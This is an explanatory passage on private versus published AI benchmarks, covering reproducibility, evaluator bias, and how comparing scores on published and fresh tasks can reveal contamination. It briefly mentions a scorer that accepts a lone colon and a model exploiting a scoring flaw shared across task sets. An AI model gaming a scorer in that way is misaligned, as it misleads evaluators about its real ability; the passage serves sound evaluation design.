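Keeping a test secret from developers also prevents other researchers from checking it. If a private task has a wrong answer key, or its scorer accepts a lone colon as a correct answer, outsiders have little chance of noticing. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about the risks of relying on private evaluators. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that trust in a result depends largely on whether others can reproduce it, according to Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*. A private evaluator could also favour a client without anyone finding out.

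This objection is serious if a test stays secret permanently, but much less so if it is secret only until it has been used. After testing the models, an evaluator could publish the tasks, scorer and transcripts, then write new tasks for the next round. Outsiders could then check the results without developers seeing the next tasks in advance. The main drawback is that good tasks are expensive to write, especially ones that take a skilled person days to complete.

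Publishing old tasks also helps the evaluator detect gaming. Suppose a model gets 85% on 200 published tasks and 60% on 200 new ones of the same difficulty. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 points, so the model has probably benefited from the published set. The evaluator can't tell from this comparison whether the developer trained on those tasks deliberately or collected them from the internet by accident. The comparison also wouldn't reveal a scoring flaw that both sets share, because a model could exploit it on the new tasks as well as the old ones.
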